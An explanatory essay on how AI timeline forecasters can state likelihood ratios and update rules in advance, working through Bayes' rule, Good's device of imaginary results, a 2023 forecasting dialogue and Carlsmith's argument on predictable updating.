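# Stating in advance how evidence should change AI timeline forecasts

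## Timelines, likelihood ratios and update rules

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which artificial intelligence reaches some defined level. Most forecasters ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most of the mental work people do, though definitions vary. Their dates differ by decades, and a new AI result seldom brings them closer because people on each side can interpret it to fit the date they already had. One proposed remedy is for forecasters to publish, before the evidence comes in, the credence (the probability a person gives to a claim) they will hold after each thing they might observe. Such a statement is an update rule, and an observation that a forecaster names in advance as evidence about timelines is a signpost.

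### The present spread of forecasts

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) provides one measure of the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The survey defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

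The institute then asked how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. Assuming this happens, the median expert's year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

Summaries can easily omit the condition. "Experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the 20% probability that the median expert assigns to no such agreement this century. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by the remaining 80% gives about 40% by 2050 and about 20% by 2039, and moves the even-odds year to some point in the 15 years after 2050. These figures are rough because the median answers to the two questions need not come from the same person. A footnote to the survey describes the event as a commercial system outperforming top human performance on the vast majority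 of non-physical work tasks. That standard is harder in one respect, because the system must beat top performers instead of the 90th percentile, but easier in another, because "the vast majority" of tasks can leave out whole occupations.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a much earlier date. In 2026 his median year for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, with an 80% interval from 2027 to some point after 2050. So a short-timeline forecaster, whose median is within a few years, can still give some probability to the date that a long-timeline forecaster, whose median is decades away, thinks most reasonable. They disagree about where most of the probability lies. A single event therefore seldom refutes either of them, and it is more useful to ask how far the event should shift their probabilities.

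*Shrinking AGI timelines*, by 80,000 Hours, compared five groups of experts and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years, though it judged none of the forecasts especially reliable. A series of published dates cannot show whether forecasters changed their estimates as much as they would have said they should if someone had asked them beforehand.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

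Write H for the hypothesis that AGI, on some fixed definition, arrives by some fixed date, and E for an observation that may or may not turn up before then. P(H) is the forecaster's credence in H now, and P(H | E) is their credence in H on the supposition that E is true. Bayes' rule relates the two:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The same rule holds for the negation of H:

P(not-H | E) = P(E | not-H) × P(not-H) / P(E)

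Divide the upper line by the lower and P(E) cancels, which leaves

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)] × [P(H) / P(not-H)]

The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its negation, so the left side is the odds of H after observing E, and the last bracket is the odds beforehand. The bracket between them is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of E if H is true divided by the probability of E if H is false. To update, we multiply the earlier odds by this ratio. The statistician I. J. Good (1950) set out the rule in this form in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* and called the multiplier the "factor" in favour of a hypothesis, a term that Alan Turing had suggested to him in conversation in 1940.

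In the example used in the following sections, a forecaster has a credence of 20% in AGI by some date. They think E has an 80% probability if AGI is coming by then and a 20% probability if it is not. It helps to picture a hundred equally likely possible futures.

| | E occurs | E does not occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by the date | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No AGI by the date | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 32 | 68 | 100 |

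Suppose a forecaster has 20% credence in a timeline hypothesis, and evidence E has an 80% chance of occurring if the hypothesis is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio of E is 80/20, or 4. If E occurs, the odds rise from 1/4 to 1, and credence rises to 50%. If E doesn't occur, the likelihood ratio is 20/80, the odds fall to 1/16, and credence falls to about 6%. Counting 100 possible futures gives the same results. E occurs in 32 of them, and the hypothesis is true in 16 of those. E doesn't occur in the other 68, and the hypothesis is true in 4 of those.

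People who agree on the likelihood ratio will still disagree about AGI if they started with different probabilities. Someone who starts at 2% and accepts the factor of 4 ends at about 7.5%, while someone who starts at 60% ends at about 86%.

The likelihood ratio for E also does not determine how much the forecast should change if E does not occur. Suppose the forecaster had given E an 8% probability if AGI is coming and 2% if it is not. The ratio is still 4, so E would still raise the forecast from 20% to 50%. But E's absence would lower it only to about 19%, because the forecaster expected that absence either way. A complete rule therefore needs one figure for E and another for its absence.

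Multiplying the separate likelihood ratios of several signposts can overstate the evidence if the signposts are related. Good imagines a hat that holds ten fair dice and one loaded die, which lands on six a third of the time. Someone draws a die and throws eight sixes in nine throws. Each six doubles the odds that the die is loaded and the single miss cuts them by a fifth, so the odds go from 10 to 1 against to about 20 to 1 in favor. Multiplying works here because the throws of any given die are independent of each other. Signposts in AI rarely are. If one new model passes two similar coding tests in the same month, a forecaster who applies a factor of 4 twice goes from 20% to 80%. But the second pass may have been almost certain after the first, in which case the forecast should still be near 50%.

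This arithmetic concerns credences that a person holds at one moment. To derive what they should believe later, we also need the principle of conditionalization. Under this principle, a person who learns E and nothing more should change their credence in H to the one they previously held conditional on E. An update rule is in effect a public promise to conditionalize on a particular E. A forecaster follows the rule by moving their forecast by the announced amount when E is observed. Any other update departs from the rule, even if there is a good reason for it.

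### Forecasts, bets and policies that resemble update rules

A complete rule might read: "My credence that AGI will exist by the end of 2039 is 20%. If an AI system passes this test by 31 December 2028, I will raise it to 50%. If none has, I will lower it to 6%." Many statements that look like commitments of this kind are weaker.

A forecast of E determines only the 32 in the table's bottom row. Another forecaster might also think E is 32% likely, but believe this is true whether or not AGI is near. If E happened, that forecaster should not change their AGI timeline.

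METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates each system's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that it completes at a stated success rate. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the longest horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the progress expected by the end of the year had happened with more than seven months left. The published forecasts do not link the horizon to the AGI date, so they cannot be used to work out how much earlier than 2050 the median expert should now expect AGI. A panelist can treat the result as important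 or unimportant without contradicting any published forecast.

A bet on E does not commit the bettor to any particular change in their AGI timeline if E occurs. Good recommended betting as a way to sharpen probability judgements, and thought Britain's Meteorological Office should offer odds with its weather forecasts. In the running example, a ticket that pays a dollar if E occurs is worth 32 cents, both to someone who treats E as evidence about AGI and to someone who thinks E has no bearing on it. Losing the bet shows that someone misjudged E or was unlucky, but not what they should now think about timelines.

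A policy that triggers on E is different again, because it ties an action to the observation. For example, a company might promise to halt training if a model passes a certain test. Good discusses a wartime example, Abraham Wald's method of quality control, which thousands of American factories used. Inspectors test items from a batch one at a time and stop when the evidence for or against the batch reaches a level they set in advance for accepting or rejecting it. In Good's version, these levels depend on the initial odds, how bad each kind of error would be, and the cost of another test. Two people with the same update rule can therefore set very different triggers. If one is more worried about acting too late, they may act at a credence of 10%, while the other waits for 60%. Inferring someone's credence from their policy, or their policy from their credence, therefore requires guessing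 at their values.

In practice, people say, "If an AI did that, it would change my mind." This doesn't specify how much their forecast would change. A move from 20% to 22% would satisfy it, and so would a move from 20% to 70%, but only the larger move would make the feat a crux, an observation or belief that moves one side of a dispute substantially towards the other. The sentence also has no deadline, which I think is the worse fault because it is harder to notice. In the running example, the forecaster must drop to 6% if E does not happen. Without a date, there is never a day on which E has failed to happen, so a forecaster with short timelines can wait indefinitely for the decisive breakthrough without ever having to lower their probability.

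### Imaginary results and the two-year challenge

The idea of consulting evidence one does not yet have is at least as old as Good's book, which calls it the device of imaginary results. Good wanted to help people who had no idea what probability to give a strange hypothesis, such as that a certain man is telepathic. He asks them to imagine that the man correctly guesses twenty random digits in a row. Chance would produce that once in 10^20 attempts, while a perfect telepath would do it every time, so the likelihood ratio is 10^20. If that result would leave you thinking telepathy more likely than not, your probability today must be above 10^-20. If only three correct guesses would leave you below one half, your probability today must be below 10^-3. The two imagined results give lower and upper bounds on a probability you could not have stated directly.

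Good's device works backwards from an imagined final credence to the present one, whereas an update rule works forwards. Both use the same arithmetic, so the device is a useful check on the rule. Suppose the forecaster at 20% announces that E would take them to 90%. Their odds would have to rise from 1/4 to 9, which requires a likelihood ratio of 36. E would have that ratio if, for example, it were 72% likely if AGI is coming and 2% likely if it is not. If the forecaster thinks the ratio is only 4, a final credence of 90% implies that they started near 69%, so they have to revise the ratio or one of their two credences.

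Good thought it natural to demand such consistency of judgements made within a short period, but he hardly expected anyone's judgements to stay constant over a long one. Update rules about AI, however, commonly have to last for years.

The version better known in debates about AI is a challenge from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he recalls a conference panel at which most of the eminent researchers on stage agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them to name the least impressive accomplishment that they were very confident nobody could manage within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. The other concerned Winograd schemas, short puzzles that require common sense to work out what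 a pronoun refers to. Programs had recently scored between 50% and 60% on them, and the panelist was confident that they would not reach 80% or 90% within two years. A few months later, scores rose unexpectedly but stayed below 80%.

Yudkowsky argues that anyone who can rule things out ten years ahead should easily be able to rule out weaker things two years ahead, and should have a list ready. He took the panelists' silence as a sign that their confident long timelines weren't based on any model of progress. That seems too strong. A person can have good grounds for thinking that many pieces are missing without knowing which narrow feats will turn out to be easy, and that is hard to work out on the spot when an audience member asks. Naming a feat in public can also make it more likely to happen. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was in the room, and Yudkowsky himself remarks that the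 panelists knew he might have his company do whatever they named.

The challenge sets a deadline, which "it would change my mind" does not, but it doesn't specify how much the panelist should change their AGI forecast. If the Winograd score had reached 80% in time, the panelist would have been wrong about Winograd schemas but could have kept their original date for AGI.

Chess is an earlier example. Some people once thought that a computer could win the world championship only through progress towards AGI. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, Yudkowsky took the main lesson to be that techniques that do not generalise easily can succeed at chess. That reading raises P(E | not-H) after E has occurred, which moves the likelihood ratio towards 1. The revision may well have been right, but someone who had written down a ratio of 4 before the match would have had to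 revise it openly and explain what they had since learned about chess.

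## What three forecasters said would change their minds in 2023

In November 2023, Habryka brought together three people who had each spent hundreds of hours on AI timelines. In *AI Timelines*, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch and Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, typed to one another for three hours on LessWrong, the forum that Habryka runs. They used numbers and tried something closer to an update rule than Yudkowsky's panelists had, who had to improvise in front of an audience. Habryka first asked when AI systems would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. Erdil also saw a one-in-three chance that it would take more than 75 years.

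### Reasons for the disagreement

Kokotajlo and Cotra both forecast by estimating how much computation it would take to train a sufficiently capable system and when developers will have that much. Kokotajlo's estimate of the requirement was a few orders of magnitude lower than Cotra's. He thought GPT-4, then the leading model, already coded so well that it could not be ten years and 10,000 times more training computation away from doing a remote OpenAI engineer's job at ten times human speed. Cotra replied that a gap of about that size seemed right to her. Since 2020 she had repeatedly overestimated how easily impressive lab results would turn into economic value. She also thought that models were poor at learning new things on the spot and unreliable when given strange or hostile inputs.

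Erdil gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would look back and think a model of this kind had captured most of what mattered. He said that if he were sure of that, he would more or less agree with Cotra. If the approach was wrong, he saw no other clear path to AGI and would expect AGI much later.

When asked what would change their minds, the three forecasters at first answered without numbers. Kokotajlo said he would change his forecast if he came to find slower scenarios more plausible, and he invited the others to sketch some. He was asking for an argument rather than an observation. He also asked Erdil to name a coding task that would significantly shorten Erdil's timeline if AI could do it by 2025. Erdil's reply discussed his own median date but named no task.

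Erdil did accept a different signpost, in which a system trained on platform games, point-and-click adventures and visual novels becomes decent at a first-person shooter, a type of game it has never seen, after the equivalent of an hour's play. He said that if he saw this in 2025, he would probably move substantially towards the shorter timelines. He thought AI's weak ability to apply what it has learned to an unfamiliar domain was a main reason it would not soon speed up the economy.

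In his introduction to the dialogue, Habryka wrote that such a result would move all three substantially. But according to the closing summary, which all three approved, Kokotajlo did not consider it a crux. He and Cotra both expected the first systems that could do AI research to have worse transfer than people and to make up for it with direct training on the work. Cotra would have moved towards Kokotajlo's view if she had seen very strong transfer, because fewer awkward gaps would have remained to fill. But she thought it slightly unlikely to happen soon, and thought AI could transform research without it, so she would have learned little from its absence.

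### The scenario and the three sets of credences

Near the end of the session, Kokotajlo wrote a story in six dated stages and asked what each person's credence in "AGI by 2027" would be if events reached each stage.

1. In the first quarter of 2024, a laboratory releases a bigger and better model than GPT-4. It can take a screenshot as input and respond with keystrokes and mouse clicks as well as text. It has some new abilities, though it is not very reliable at them.
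2. In the third quarter of 2024, the developers train that model to act as a general-purpose assistant. People leave it working in the background on documents and code, and it causes as much excitement as ChatGPT did.
3. In the first quarter of 2025, a still bigger model arrives, with better software around it. It plays board games and some video games decently at the first try.
4. By the third quarter of 2025, the newest model is learning continually from its customers' tasks, and the range of things it does reliably keeps growing. Millions of people treat it as a coworker. There are claims that it has roughly doubled the productivity of researchers at the leading laboratories.
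5. In the first quarter of 2026, the next version comes out but refuses to help the public with machine-learning research. Leaks indicate that it is heavily automating that research inside the company that made it.
6. In the third quarter of 2026, there is superintelligent AGI, "by whatever definition is your favorite."

Kokotajlo explained in January 2025 that this was a thought experiment. His median at the time was 2027, about a year after the story ends.

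The participants didn't give likelihood ratios, but each pair of neighbouring credences they gave implies one. For example, Cotra's credence rises from 50% to 75% at stage 4, which triples her odds, so the table lists a factor of 3 for that stage.

| Stage | Kokotajlo | Factor | Cotra | Factor | Erdil | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (November 2023) | 50% | | 20% | | 6% | |
| 1 (early 2024) | 50% | 1.0 | 28% | 1.6 | 6% | 1.0 |
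| 2 (third quarter of 2024) | 65% | 1.9 | 37% | 1.5 | 12% | 2.1 |
| 3 (early 2025) | 70% | 1.3 | 50% | 1.7 | 15% | 1.3 |
| 4 (third quarter of 2025) | 90% | 3.9 | 75% | 3.0 | 30% | 2.4 |
| 5 (early 2026) | 95% | 2.1 | 87% | 2.2 | 95% | 44 |
| 6 (third quarter of 2026) | 100% | | 100% | | 100% | |
| Stages 0 to 4 combined | | 9 | | 12 | | 7 |

Readers can multiply these factors, even though the stages are closely related, because each forecaster gave the credence they would hold after seeing everything up to that point. The factor for stage 3, for example, already accounts for stages 1 and 2. Stage 6 has no useful factor because it is the arrival of AGI.

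The three forecasters read the evidence from the start to stage 4 in much the same way. Their total factors were 9, 12 and 7, but small changes in the percentages they wrote could produce differences of that size. Kokotajlo's total would have been about 7 if he had written 87% at stage 4, and between 11 and 12 if he had written 92%. He called his numbers a first pass and said he was not confident in them. All three also found stage 4 the most informative of the first four stages.

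The three forecasters differ far more in their initial odds of AGI by 2027, which are 1 for Kokotajlo, 1/4 for Cotra and about 1/16 for Erdil. A combined factor of 7 would raise Erdil's probability only to 30%, so after almost two years of the story coming true, he would still think it less likely than Kokotajlo did at the start.

The three gave similar factors for these stages, but they had interpreted earlier evidence such as GPT-4 quite differently, and their starting odds already include those views. GPT-4's coding impressed Kokotajlo, while Erdil was struck by reports that it could not play tic-tac-toe and expected similar odd failures to stop later systems from replacing people across the economy.

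Erdil's starting figure of 6% is also hard to reconcile with what he had said earlier. If he gave a 50% chance to a model that would lead him to Cotra's forecast of 20%, he should have been at 10% or more, even if the other half of his probability contributed nothing. The discrepancy may be minor, since he had said only that he would "more or less" agree with Cotra, and he was talking about remote jobs, not AGI.

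### Erdil's jump at stage 5

Reaching stage 5 would raise Erdil's probability from 30% to 95%, multiplying his odds by about 44, whereas the other two would roughly double theirs. Another participant was surprised that someone who expects AGI to take decades would consider it nearly certain within two years once AI speeds up AI research.

Erdil took the scenario's sentence "It's basically doing all the work by itself" to mean that the system was doing nearly all the work of running an AI laboratory, and he found it hard to imagine a system that could do that but wasn't AGI. The other participant had thought the passage described a system that did the machine-learning research while people managed it. Erdil answered that in that case his credence would be far below 95%, and might be only slightly higher than at stage 4, or no higher at all.

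So Erdil's factor for stage 5 was either 44 or close to 1, depending on how one reads a single sentence. Kokotajlo ends up at 95% and Cotra at 87% either way. Erdil ends up in the same range if the factor is 44, as he meant, but stays near 30% if it is close to 1. If nobody had asked about the number, someone checking later whether he had followed his rule could have held him to an update he never meant to announce.

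The exact size of the factor deserves little weight, because near certainty a small change in a percentage is a large change in odds. If Erdil had written 93%, the factor would have been 31, and with 97% it would have been 75.

### Vague stages and a one-sided story

Several participants complained that the stages were vague. One warned that it would be hard to decide later whether the stages had happened. Kokotajlo agreed, said he had written the scenario hastily, and asked for help making it more precise.

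In stage 3, the system plays "some video games decently on the first try," but the scenario does not specify what its developers trained it on. One participant observed that someone with Erdil's views ought to care a great deal about that. Success is weak evidence of transfer if the games resemble the ones in training, but if they are of a new kind, stage 3 comes close to the demonstration that Erdil had said would move him substantially. He gave stage 3 a factor of 1.3, while moving him to Cotra's initial 20% would take a factor of about 4. He presumably had familiar games in mind, but the scenario's wording covers both kinds of game.

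Later stages rely on claims and leaks. A forecaster who reaches stage 4 has to decide whether researchers' productivity must actually have doubled or whether it is enough for people to claim it has.

The event being forecast was also unclear. The conversation had opened with a defined event, the ability to replace 99% of remote jobs, but the exercise switched to "AGI" without defining it, and nobody settled whether "by 2027" included 2027 itself. Cotra had already said that she disliked the term because the first systems to transform research might lack the flexible learning that people associate with it. Erdil expected definitions of AGI to diverge as AI improved. The table's three columns may therefore describe somewhat different events.

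Habryka wrote that they were also short of time, which kept them from going into as much depth as they would have liked. Kokotajlo reported in January 2025 that he and others had since run the exercise several times, and that participants got more out of having to write down their own median scenario than out of the discussion.

Another limitation is that all the stages come from someone with short timelines and lead towards AGI, so no credence ever falls. Earlier in the session, Erdil had described his own median scenario, in which developers run into supply limits on computing power after 5 to 10 years, AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in perhaps five years, and individual laboratories earn around $30 billion a year within ten. By January 2025 one commenter already judged this too slow. Nobody in 2023 asked the three what their credences would be as Erdil's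 scenario unfolded, so the dialogue does not record what they would think if AI stalled. The session closed with a proposal that several people write scenarios and the others forecast how they would respond to each.

### Evidence mixed with the passage of time

The dates create a further problem that the participants did not mention. Anyone who reaches stage 4 in the third quarter of 2025 has learned both that capable assistants exist and that nearly two years have passed without AGI. The second fact is evidence against AGI by 2027, because less time remains for it to arrive. The factors in the table combine the effects of both facts.

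Suppose each forecaster spreads their probability of AGI by 2027 evenly over four years, and two years pass without AGI or any other notable development. Two years without AGI had a 50% chance of happening if AGI arrives by the deadline and a 100% chance if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is 1/2. Kokotajlo's probability would fall from 50% to 33%, Cotra's from 20% to 11% and Erdil's from 6% to 3%.

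On this assumption, the assistants themselves must count for twice as much as the table suggests. To reach 90% at stage 4, Kokotajlo would need a factor of 18 from technical progress, because the lost time contributes a factor of 1/2. But if he had expected AGI to come late in the period, with only a tenth of the probability in the first two years, the lost time would contribute a factor of 0.9 and the progress a factor of 10. His published numbers are consistent with both explanations. The factor of 1.0 that he and Erdil gave stage 1 also has two possible explanations. They may have thought a better model than GPT-4 would be uninformative, or that it would be mildly encouraging but only enough to offset the months that had passed.

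The dates also cause a practical difficulty. If the assistants of stage 4 arrive a year late, it isn't clear whether Kokotajlo should still go to 90%. He would have the evidence he described, but there would be a year less for AGI to follow, and his list gives no figure for that case. It would have helped to ask each person for two credences at every date, one if the stage has happened and one if it hasn't. Because both credences would be for the same date, the difference between them would isolate the effect of the stage.

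### One bit of evidence, or a factor of three

Before the exercise, Cotra gave about a 25% chance that AI able to replace 99% of remote jobs would arrive within three or four years, and Kokotajlo gave 50%. She said this gap was "literally one bit of evidence" that one of them saw and the other didn't. She added that one bit is easy to find somewhere, and that it is hard to argue about whether it really is one bit.

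A bit of evidence normally means a likelihood ratio of 2, which doubles the odds. That would take Cotra from 25% only to 40%. Going from 25% to 50% doubles the probability but triples the odds, from 1/3 to 1, so it requires about 1.6 bits.

She was right in one sense. If the event happens, Kokotajlo's forecast does better by exactly one bit, because he gave it twice the probability she did. If it doesn't happen, her forecast does better by about 0.6 bits, because she gave that outcome 75% and he gave it 50%. The factor of 3 takes both outcomes into account, while the one-bit difference applies only if the event happens.

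Her practical point still holds after the correction. Two separate disagreements, each worth a factor of about 1.7, would produce the whole gap. They might be over questions such as how much longer developers will need to make AI reliable, where it is hard to show that the right factor is 1.7 rather than 1.

### Cotra's ratios of August 2022

Cotra had published likelihood ratios before, but for a change she had already made. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) revised her forecasts for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. Her median moved from about 2050, in her 2020 forecast, to about 2040. Her probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, and by 2050 from 50% to 60%.

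She divided the new odds by the old ones and got a ratio of about 3 for arrival by 2036 and 1.5 for arrival by 2050. The same two years of evidence gave different ratios for different deadlines, so an update rule has to specify a deadline in its hypothesis. The first ratio would raise a probability from 25% to about 50%, a gap that she and Kokotajlo would later find so hard to argue about.

The arithmetic is the same as in the table above, but the 2023 figures were stated in advance, so they could conflict with what the forecasters later did. A ratio calculated from the old and new credences will match them whatever they are. If Cotra had moved to 25% for 2036, she would have reported a ratio of about 1.9, and nothing she had published in advance would have shown that this was too small an update.

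She also said her ratios reflected both what she had seen and what she had concluded from further thought. Some benchmarks had improved faster than forecasters predicted, which she counted as a reason for shorter timelines, though she was unsure how strong a reason. But she first listed a change in her view of what it would take. She now thought automating most of machine-learning research would be enough, whereas she had previously pictured a system that could do almost any remote scientific job. She had also found that her 2020 report understated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar could buy. It would have been hard to write an update rule for either of these in advance, since neither was an event she had been waiting for.

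In a footnote to the 2022 post, Cotra did describe one future observation that would count as evidence that AI could learn new skills efficiently: a model trained on various video games learning to play an unfamiliar one decently after a few hours. Erdil accepted nearly the same demonstration fifteen months later, and neither of them ever quantified it.

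## What a set of announced updates must add up to

A forecaster cannot choose the numbers in an update rule one at a time. Before anyone knows whether E will occur, the credence they would hold with E and the credence they would hold without it, each weighted by its probability, must average to the credence they hold today. This requirement is known as conservation of expected evidence. In the running example, E has a 32% probability and leads to 50%, while its absence has a 68% probability and leads to 5.9%:

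0.32 × 50% + 0.68 × 5.9% = 16% + 4% = 20%

In symbols:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not-E) × P(H | not-E)

The same holds for a longer list of outcomes, provided that exactly one of them must occur.

Suppose a forecaster says, "If an AI system passes this test by the deadline, I will go from 20% to 50%. Otherwise I will stay at 20%." The average of these two forecasts, weighted by how likely each outcome is, is more than 20% unless the test has no chance of being passed. The forecaster must either start from a higher figure or lower the forecast if no system passes in time.

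Readers can also use the equation to work out how likely a forecaster must think E is. If p is the present credence, q the credence if E happens and r the credence if it doesn't, then P(E) = (p − r) / (q − r). A forecaster who is now at 20%, and would move to 50% if E happened and 6% if it didn't, must give E a probability of about 32%. If the same person has said elsewhere that E is more likely than not, at least one of their numbers is wrong.

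Passing this check shows only that the numbers are consistent. A forecaster who gives E a 50% chance, and would move from 20% to 21% if E happens and to 19% if it doesn't, passes even if E is so important that it should move them much further.

### How likely a large rise can be

The last term in the equation can't be negative, so P(E) × q can't exceed p, which means P(E) is at most p/q. Someone whose forecast would rise from 15% to 30% on seeing E can give E a probability of at most 50%, and must lower the forecast if E doesn't appear. The more likely they thought E was, the more they must lower it.

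| Probability of E | Credence if E occurs | Credence if E does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 13.3% |
| 25% | 30% | 10% |
| 40% | 30% | 5% |
| 50% | 30% | 0% |

A long-timeline forecaster therefore can't treat a feat as nearly certain to happen soon and also say it would double their credence in early AGI. By the same bound, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil could have given the first four stages of the story in the 2023 dialogue probabilities of at most 56%, 27% and 20% respectively.

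### Expecting to be more worried later

*Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) applies this reasoning to fear of AI. Joe Carlsmith had noticed that many people became much more worried each time a better model came out. That made sense if the model surprised them, but people who had expected it should have been worried already. He was writing about the probability of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, but the same arithmetic applies to forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

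In his main example, a person is 80% confident that GPT-6, at the time a hypothetical future model, will be "scary smart". They would put the probability of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their probability today should then be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But they may feel no alarm today and answer 10%. Or they may do the calculation but guess that a scary-smart model would raise their probability only to 20%, which gives 18% overall. In either case, they jump to 50% if the model turns out to be scary smart.

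Carlsmith shows how such a person could lose money. Suppose they agree now to sell a ticket for $30 if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart. The ticket pays $100 if there is a catastrophe. At their predicted 20%, the ticket would be worth $20, so the deal looks profitable. Once they have seen the model and moved to 50%, they have to sell for $30 a ticket they now value at $50.

He thought he had made this mistake himself. In 2021 he published a 5% probability of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% probability that sufficiently advanced and agentic AI would exist by then. Even if all the risk came from worlds with such AI, these two numbers implied a risk of only about 8% once it existed. When he imagined facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more frightened than that. He soon more than doubled his estimate. In 2021 he should have given an increase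 that large at most a 50% chance.

The bound is especially tight for very small probabilities. Carlsmith takes a figure of one in five million from David Thorstad, a sceptic about AI risk who also doubts that estimating it is sound. Anyone at that figure must give at most a 1-in-50,000 chance to ever reaching 1%. If an impressive GPT-6 would raise them to 1%, they must have considered such a model almost impossible. Carlsmith makes a similar point about people waiting for academic approval. If there is a 10% chance of a paper in *Nature* that would raise someone's probability to 1%, they should already be at 0.1% or above.

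A forecaster can look for this problem by listing the news they expect. *Some of my predictable updates on AI* does this for several developments. For example, its author gives about a 70% probability to major US government moves on AI by the end of 2024, and expects them to be mostly good or neutral for existential risk. The author would count harmful bills gaining support as a violation of the prediction, and says that any surprise would probably be bad. It is coherent to expect mildly reassuring news while thinking that a surprise would probably be worse. But the author admits that "major moves" is vague, so it would be hard to tell afterwards whether the expected moves had happened.

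### Predictable directions and unsteady credences

A rational person can often predict which way they will update. The forecaster in the running example is 68% confident that their credence will fall. Carlsmith describes someone about to open the newspaper who is already 99% sure who won an election. Their confidence will very probably rise by one point, but there is a 1% chance that it will fall by 99.

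He thinks people should usually expect to move towards what they now believe, so someone who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe should expect to grow calmer. But he describes an exception, which he credits to Katja Grace. A person in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and that, if there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. They now put their risk of death at 8%, but there is an 80% chance that they will find no sign and raise their estimate to 10%. Similarly, someone who thinks that AGI is likely but probably safe can expect to become more worried as AGI approaches. The waterfall example justifies a rise of only two percentage points, though, and wouldn't justify a jump to 50%.

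Carlsmith's argument also assumes that the later credence deserves trust. A person with a phobia of flying knows that they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, but that is no reason to think so today. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self about AI because he will have seen more by then, though he calls this a judgement call. An update rule should therefore use the credence that a forecaster thinks E would justify, which may differ from the one they expect to have. This does not settle whether they must follow the rule once they see E.

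He also doesn't want people to defend an old number for the sake of consistency. If someone said 0.1% last year and 10% now seems right, they should admit the mistake and say 10%. He warns against applying the arithmetic to numbers that people produce under pressure. Someone pushed to give the probability that the next president will be a potato might say one in 10^50 and a moment later one in 10^40, without having received evidence that would justify a ten-billion-fold increase.

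Many people's worry about AI also varies from day to day, and Carlsmith was less sure what to make of that. Grace had suggested to him that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, so their answer depends on which part they are thinking about. Carlsmith thought that large swings could be rational if they averaged out correctly.

One reader of the essay found that the p/q bound on rises doesn't apply to falls. A person at 10% can have a 60% chance of falling to 5% if they have a 40% chance of rising to 17.5%, because their expected credence is still 10%. So a credence can have a more than 50% chance of halving, but not of doubling. Applying the bound to not-H shows that a fall from p to r can have a probability of at most (1 − p) / (1 − r), which is about 95% for a fall from 10% to 5%.

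Another reader used both limits to show that regular swings are hard to justify. The probability that a credence rises from 20% to 30% is at most 2/3, and the probability that it then falls back to 20% is at most 7/8. The probability of ten such cycles is at most (2/3 × 7/8)^10, or about 0.5%. Someone who expects to alternate between these two credences all year should settle on one between them.

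### The assistants that had not arrived in 2024

In a later exchange under Habryka's dialogue, Cotra applied the same principle to an event that hadn't happened. Her timelines had become much shorter, mainly because AI agents were improving on tests of programming and other technical work about twice as fast as she had expected. But agents could do coding tasks that take people more than an hour before any product could book flights, reserve restaurant tables and do simple shopping well enough for her to use it, and she had expected the opposite order.

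She told Kokotajlo that they would probably both have counted the arrival of personal assistants in 2024 as some evidence for shorter timelines, so the assistants' absence had to be "at least some evidence for longer timelines". The strength of that evidence depended on whether superintelligence by 2027 would have required such assistants as early as 2024. She thought many people firmly believed this, Kokotajlo hardly believed it, and she was somewhere in the middle. She said her timelines would have matched his if the assistants had arrived along with the faster progress on tests.

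Kokotajlo called this reasonable, but pointed out that *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he wrote in 2021, had working assistants arriving at the beginning of 2026. He had expected them only a year or two before superintelligence, because he thought a company with a popular assistant should need about two years to turn it into something that greatly speeds up the company's own research.

Both positions are coherent, because the absence of assistants is only weak evidence if a forecaster expected it whether timelines were short or long. Neither Cotra nor Kokotajlo said how likely they had thought the assistants were.

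In 2023, however, Kokotajlo said that a popular general-purpose assistant in the third quarter of 2024 would raise his credence in AGI by 2027 from 50% to 65%, which committed him to lowering it somewhat if no such assistant appeared. If he gave the assistant a 10% chance of appearing, its absence should have lowered his credence to about 48%, which fits his reply. If he gave it a 40% chance, his credence should have fallen to 40%.

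### Testing a record of past forecasts

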